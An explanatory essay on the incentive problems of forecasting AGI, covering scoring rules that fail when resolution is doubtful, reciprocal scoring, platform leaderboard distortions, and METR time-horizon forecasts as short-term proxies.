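A proper scoring rule works only if forecasters expect someone to apply it. They may doubt this for a transformative technology, because by the time it arrives the platform may have closed, the forecaster may have died, or AI may have changed the world so much that points and prize money no longer matter.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date. If it arrives, the forecaster thinks there is only a 20% chance that anyone will apply the Brier score to the forecast. If it doesn't arrive, the forecast will be scored as normal. The forecaster then gets the best expected score by reporting 17%. If there were no chance of scoring after an arrival, the best report would be zero, whatever the forecaster believed.

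The opposite can happen when "no" takes much longer to settle than "yes". *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) quotes a top forecaster on whether the US government would sue certain technology companies within four years. The forecaster explained that a "yes" would bring a lot of points, but a "no" would take years to settle, and "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then". Someone who believes the chance is 10%, and expects to care about a "no" only a tenth as much as a "yes", would do best to report 53%.

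People may also disagree about whether the event has happened. Clear questions are hard to write even for ordinary events. Researchers had an automated system draft 14,073 forecasting questions and check them for quality, ambiguity, difficulty and whether anyone could settle them, and only 1,793 passed.

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some arguments about AGI by letting a majority of its own panel decide. But its question runs to 2100, and the institute introduced the panel as a three-year project, so the panel may no longer exist when a vote is needed.

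The share of votes that someone predicts for an outcome can also differ from the probability they give it, as titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that every panelist will call AI progress rapid and a 40% chance that none will. Asked what share of the panel will choose "rapid", the forecaster should answer 100% if the penalty is the size of the error, and 60% if it is the square of the error. Only the 60% answer matches the probability, and it would no longer match if the panel might be divided.

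### Scoring forecasters against one another

Before the outcome is known, forecasters can be scored on how well they predict one another's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide people with good track records into two separate groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully and report honestly, each person can best predict that group's median by doing the same.

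However, forecasters could also win the prize by matching on answers that took little or no work. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. Karger and colleagues show that only careful answers are stable if everyone expects careful forecasters to agree and knows that at least one forecaster will always do the work.

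#### The test

They tested the method on ten questions whose answers were due within a month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The 1,284 participants were split into three groups. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, a second competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and the third had no incentive to be accurate.

The group matching the panel did about as well as the group scored on accuracy. On the main measure, which used each person's median, the two groups had almost identical errors (p = 0.40 for the difference), and both did better than the third group. On a second measure, which used five percentiles, the group scored on accuracy did slightly better than the group matching the panel (p = 0.03).

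The second measure adds up the squared distance from each of the five percentiles to the true value, so a forecaster would do best to give the same number five times. It therefore rewards false precision and can't show which group was better at judging its own uncertainty.

The test also left out the hardest part of the problem, because the superforecasters whose answers served as the target were themselves competing on accuracy, with real outcomes due within weeks. For AGI, neither group would have an outcome to motivate accurate forecasts. In a second study, Karger and colleagues had two teams of a dozen excellent forecasters predict each other's estimates of how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams' answers converged, but the method rewards agreement, so this is weak evidence that they were right.

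#### Private knowledge and public medians

Reciprocal scoring discourages people from using what only they know. Karger and colleagues answer that in a large team, someone else will probably know it too. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a certain article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. This argument works for published articles, but not for AI companies' secrets. An engineer who has seen an unreleased system would have to ignore it to score well if nobody on the other team knew about it.

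Well-known forecasts cause a related problem, because forecasters who want to match one another rely on them too heavily. Suppose each forecaster has one private clue about the arrival date, everyone can also see one public clue, and all the clues are equally reliable. An honest estimate gives each clue half the weight. A forecaster who cares equally about being right and matching the others should give the private clue only a third, because everyone else's answer also leans towards the public one, and a forecaster who cares only about matching should ignore the private clue. For AGI, the obvious public clue is the latest Metaculus median, and a group could match one another perfectly by copying it.

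The method still seems useful as a supplement, which is how *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) presents it. It gives forecasters a reason to work on questions that would otherwise earn them nothing. But a high score shows that someone understands how other good forecasters think, so if those forecasters all share a mistake about AGI, the method rewards people for predicting that mistake.

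### Faults in forecasting platforms

Even when a platform can settle a question, its scoring rules may reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Sempere and Lawsen found that Good Judgment Open and several similar sites averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was actually open. On questions about whether something will arrive by a deadline, this gives forecasters an incentive to overstate the event's probability early on. Metaculus removes that incentive by assigning a score of zero to the time remaining after a question ends early.

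In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question closes with a "no" after a year. If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. The best forecast for those two weeks is therefore 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or 74%, from someone who believes 10%. For a 1% chance of an event within a day, on a question open for two years, the same formula gives about 88%. (The paper gives 99.86%, apparently by mistake.)

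Leaderboards can also give forecasters a reason not to share what they know. Good Judgment Open, for example, ranks people in each challenge by how much more accurate they were than the crowd, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Sempere and Lawsen report that one AI tournament with $50,000 in prizes began requiring comments after few people took part in its first round, and that a leading forecaster admitted to commenting less when there was money at stake. Missing comments are a particular loss on long-range questions, because for many years readers can judge little except the reasoning.

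A prize for the top few places also rewards unusual forecasts. In a simulated tournament with five questions and 30 other players, a player who knew the true distributions and reported them honestly finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting two of the answers could raise that to 17.3%. With more than about ten questions, the incentive to distort any one answer was much smaller. The competition to be known as the person who predicted AGI has only one question, and anyone who names the same year as everyone else shares the credit.

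Forecasters can also improve an average Brier score by avoiding hard questions. Someone whose average is 0.16 can expect to worsen it by answering any question with a true probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know the exact probability. Many of the most useful questions about AGI are in that range. Sempere and Lawsen suggest requiring everyone to answer every question, and replacing fixed prizes with a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets.

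### Short-term questions as substitutes

Questions that settle within a year or two avoid most of these problems. Some of the best known concern METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey on April 20, 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours, and the median member of the public 3 hours.

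On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This put the year's record above the public's median forecast and close to the other two groups' medians, with more than seven months left in which the record could rise but not fall. It suggested that all three groups had underestimated the pace of progress. But it was one model on one measure, and some forecasters may have answered after seeing it.

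The same survey asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median answers were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The experts' two forecasts imply that the horizon would double about every seven months as it rose from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, then only every 29 to 39 months as it rose to eight hours in 2030. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, or they may have answered the questions separately. A result for 2026 would test the first rate but not the slowdown, which matters much more for AGI.

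#### An older record

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Metaculus forecasts underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors roughly cancelled, so the questions taken together showed no bias.

This could be a reason to expect AGI sooner for someone who believes it depends mainly on how well AI does in tests, or later for someone who believes it depends on computing power. Neither conclusion is very secure. Prieto doubted that some of the measures had much to do with AI, since one tracked supercomputers that mostly run other calculations.

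The forecasts were also only a little better than chance. Their average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's questions about continuous quantities, and about 30% of them did no better than a flat distribution. Accuracy was not noticeably worse for questions that took about two years to settle than for those that settled within a year. But two years is short compared with forecasts of AGI decades ahead, and the 42 questions without clear answers included some with the longest horizons.

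#### From a benchmark to an arrival date

Forecasters' short-term records are evidence about arrival dates only if their views of AGI imply different short-term results. Suppose one model of AI progress assigns an 80% chance to a benchmark being beaten this year and a 60% chance to AGI arriving by 2036, while another assigns 50% and 10%. If we trust the two models equally, our own probability of AGI by 2036 is 35%. If the benchmark is beaten, the Bayes factor is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, in favour of the first model, and our probability rises to 41%. If both models had assigned an 80% chance to the benchmark being beaten, our probability would have stayed at 35%.

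Even the rise to 41% is justified only if each model correctly links the benchmark to AGI. Someone could forecast every benchmark correctly and still be wrong about whether a system that passes them can do a lawyer's job. Accurate short-term forecasts are good evidence that a forecaster follows AI closely and doesn't exaggerate, but only weak evidence that they are right about the steps that no current benchmark measures.

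People who expect different arrival dates could make these records more useful by looking for questions on which they disagree now. Iris and Tom, who gave 50% and 10% to arrival by the same date, might agree about every benchmark due next year, in which case scoring those predictions would not help compare their forecasts. If they disagree about whether AI will be able to run a six-month project unaided within three years, they should record their probabilities for that and how much each outcome would change their AGI forecasts.
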